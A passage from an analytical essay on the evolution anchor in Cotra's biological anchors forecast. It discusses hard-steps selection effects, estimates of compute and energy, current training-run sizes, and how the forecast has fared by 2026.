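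Schulman's point holds when success requires several hard steps in sequence. In the earlier example, two steps each have an expected wait of a thousand times the habitable period, so only about one separate run in two million completes both. One continuous run keeps the first step while waiting for the second, so both will have happened after about 2,000 habitable periods on average. A simulated planet can be kept habitable for that long, whereas real stars eventually make their planets uninhabitable.

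We can make this more general with a formula from Shulman and Bostrom. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *t* is proportional to *t*^*n*, as long as *t* is short compared with the expected waits. A run that is *s* times as long therefore succeeds *s*^*n* times as often, and it can replace *N* separate runs if *s* is about *N*^(1/*n*). For Hanson's 10^20 planets, this gives:

| Hard steps | Length of one run that replaces 10^20 separate runs |
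|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 times Earth's |
| 3 | 5 million times |
| 6 | 2,000 times |
| 12 | 50 times |

A correction of six orders of magnitude corresponds to between three and four hard steps. With a single hard step, a long run has no earlier progress to keep while it waits, so Schulman's point makes no difference. The point also fails if a run can get stuck. For example, if the first nervous system blocks all better ones, continuing the simulation is useless and the engineer has to start again.

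Erdil also argued for the bottom of the range. He thinks all the capabilities that matter for general intelligence developed within about the last 10 million years. If hard steps are spread evenly through Earth's history, the latest one would have come around 300 million years ago, so none falls in the recent period and the anchor needs no correction. Ahuja and Schmidt agree that this follows from these two assumptions but warn that the numbers depend heavily on Hanson's model.

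Apes, ravens and perhaps elephants can plan or solve unfamiliar problems, and some monkeys nearly match apes on the standard tests. Part of what general intelligence requires is therefore probably much older than 10 million years, contrary to the claim that everything important is recent. Convergence helps Erdil's case by covering these older abilities, which his timing argument leaves out, though it cannot cover the recent period that the timing argument addresses. The timing argument has its own weakness, because the wait for the last step may have begun long before that step was completed.

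Convergence removes the part of Erdil's range that comes from luck in the middle stage. If the six steps in Hanson's scenario were about equally hard, each would happen on roughly one planet in a thousand at most. Taken at face value, the animal evidence limits the correction for the whole middle stage to a factor of about 35, so none of the six steps should fall there. A forecaster who had placed all six orders of magnitude in that stage would have to drop more than four of them.

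Someone who thinks the luck lay elsewhere, either in an early nervous system that happened to be extendable or in a very unlikely final step, could keep the top of the range at 10^47. But a final step that was hard for evolution may not be hard for engineers. Shulman's examples are fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which were relatively hard for evolution but are fairly easy for people, because people can plan and use theory. If language or some other human ability needed several changes that were useless on their own, an engineer who knew what was missing could make them all at once.

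### Where the anchor stands in 2026

No developer is close to using 10^41 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers reveal little about their newest models, so somebody may already have exceeded this. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked forecasters whether anyone will train a model on at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. Both figures are more than 10^13 times smaller than 10^41 FLOP.

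According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, developers would need another 20 years to get from Grok 4's training compute to the evolution anchor. They almost certainly can't sustain it that long, because much of the growth has come from spending more money. The rate still helps in judging how much the selection effect matters, since a 35-fold correction would add about two years to the wait and a million-fold correction would add nearly nine.

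Other uncertainties about the anchor are at least as large. Several critics objected that Cotra had left out the environment in which animals evolved. Ahuja and Schmidt estimated the compute needed to simulate it in two ways. Running the hardware for a detailed atmospheric simulation for a billion years would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which is negligible next to 10^41. Simulating every atom in ten billion people, then multiplying by a million to cover other life and the surroundings, would take about 10^60 FLOP. Nobody knows how much detail evolution needed, but simulating every atom seems far more than an engineer would require.

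Erdil instead based an estimate on energy. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as the Landauer limit, which rises with temperature. Earth's energy budget of about 4 × 10^24 joules a year would allow at most 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil reduced this by about 11 orders of magnitude, to 10^36 FLOP a year, because a single FLOP takes many erasures, physical systems are much less efficient than the limit, most of Earth's energy does not go into evolution, and Earth is warmer than his initial calculation assumed. Over a billion years, that gives 10^45 FLOP.

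Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the rates at which a human brain or body turns energy into computation. They got 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the brain and 2 × 10^40 using the whole body, both slightly below Cotra's figure. These numbers are rough, since they posted the work as an unpolished draft, but the agreement is some reassurance that 10^41 is a sensible total for one planet. We can't infer from it whether Earth was lucky, because an energy budget for Earth doesn't show how many planets with the same budget failed to produce intelligence.

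The forecast that contained the anchor has a mixed record. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that Cotra correctly predicted that larger training runs would keep improving AI and came close on how fast spending and chip prices would change, but that her headline median date, in the early 2050s, is no longer plausible. Her main error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She expected researchers to make training about 30% more efficient each year, based largely on a single study of image recognition, but the actual improvement was about 200%. Putting corrected growth rates into a later version of her model moves the date to about 2030.

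The evolution anchor had little to do with this error. Astral Codex Ten found that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only the human-brain anchor for tasks lasting hours to days would hardly have changed the result. The article also gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, which is Erdil's energy-based total, not Cotra's 10^41.

Cotra gave the anchor a weight of 10%, so even a correction by a factor of a million would raise the average requirement in her forecast by only 0.6 orders of magnitude. The factor of 35 would raise it by about 0.15. Marius Hobbhahn, now at the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, argued that evolution searches so inefficiently that the weight should be about 3%, which would shrink both increases.

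Ahuja and Schmidt thought in 2023 that the whole biological approach had become less informative, because forecasters could extrapolate from the progress of real AI systems instead. The evolution anchor is most useful to someone who expects that progress to stall and wants to know how much computation would be enough if engineers had to search for intelligence roughly as blindly as evolution did.
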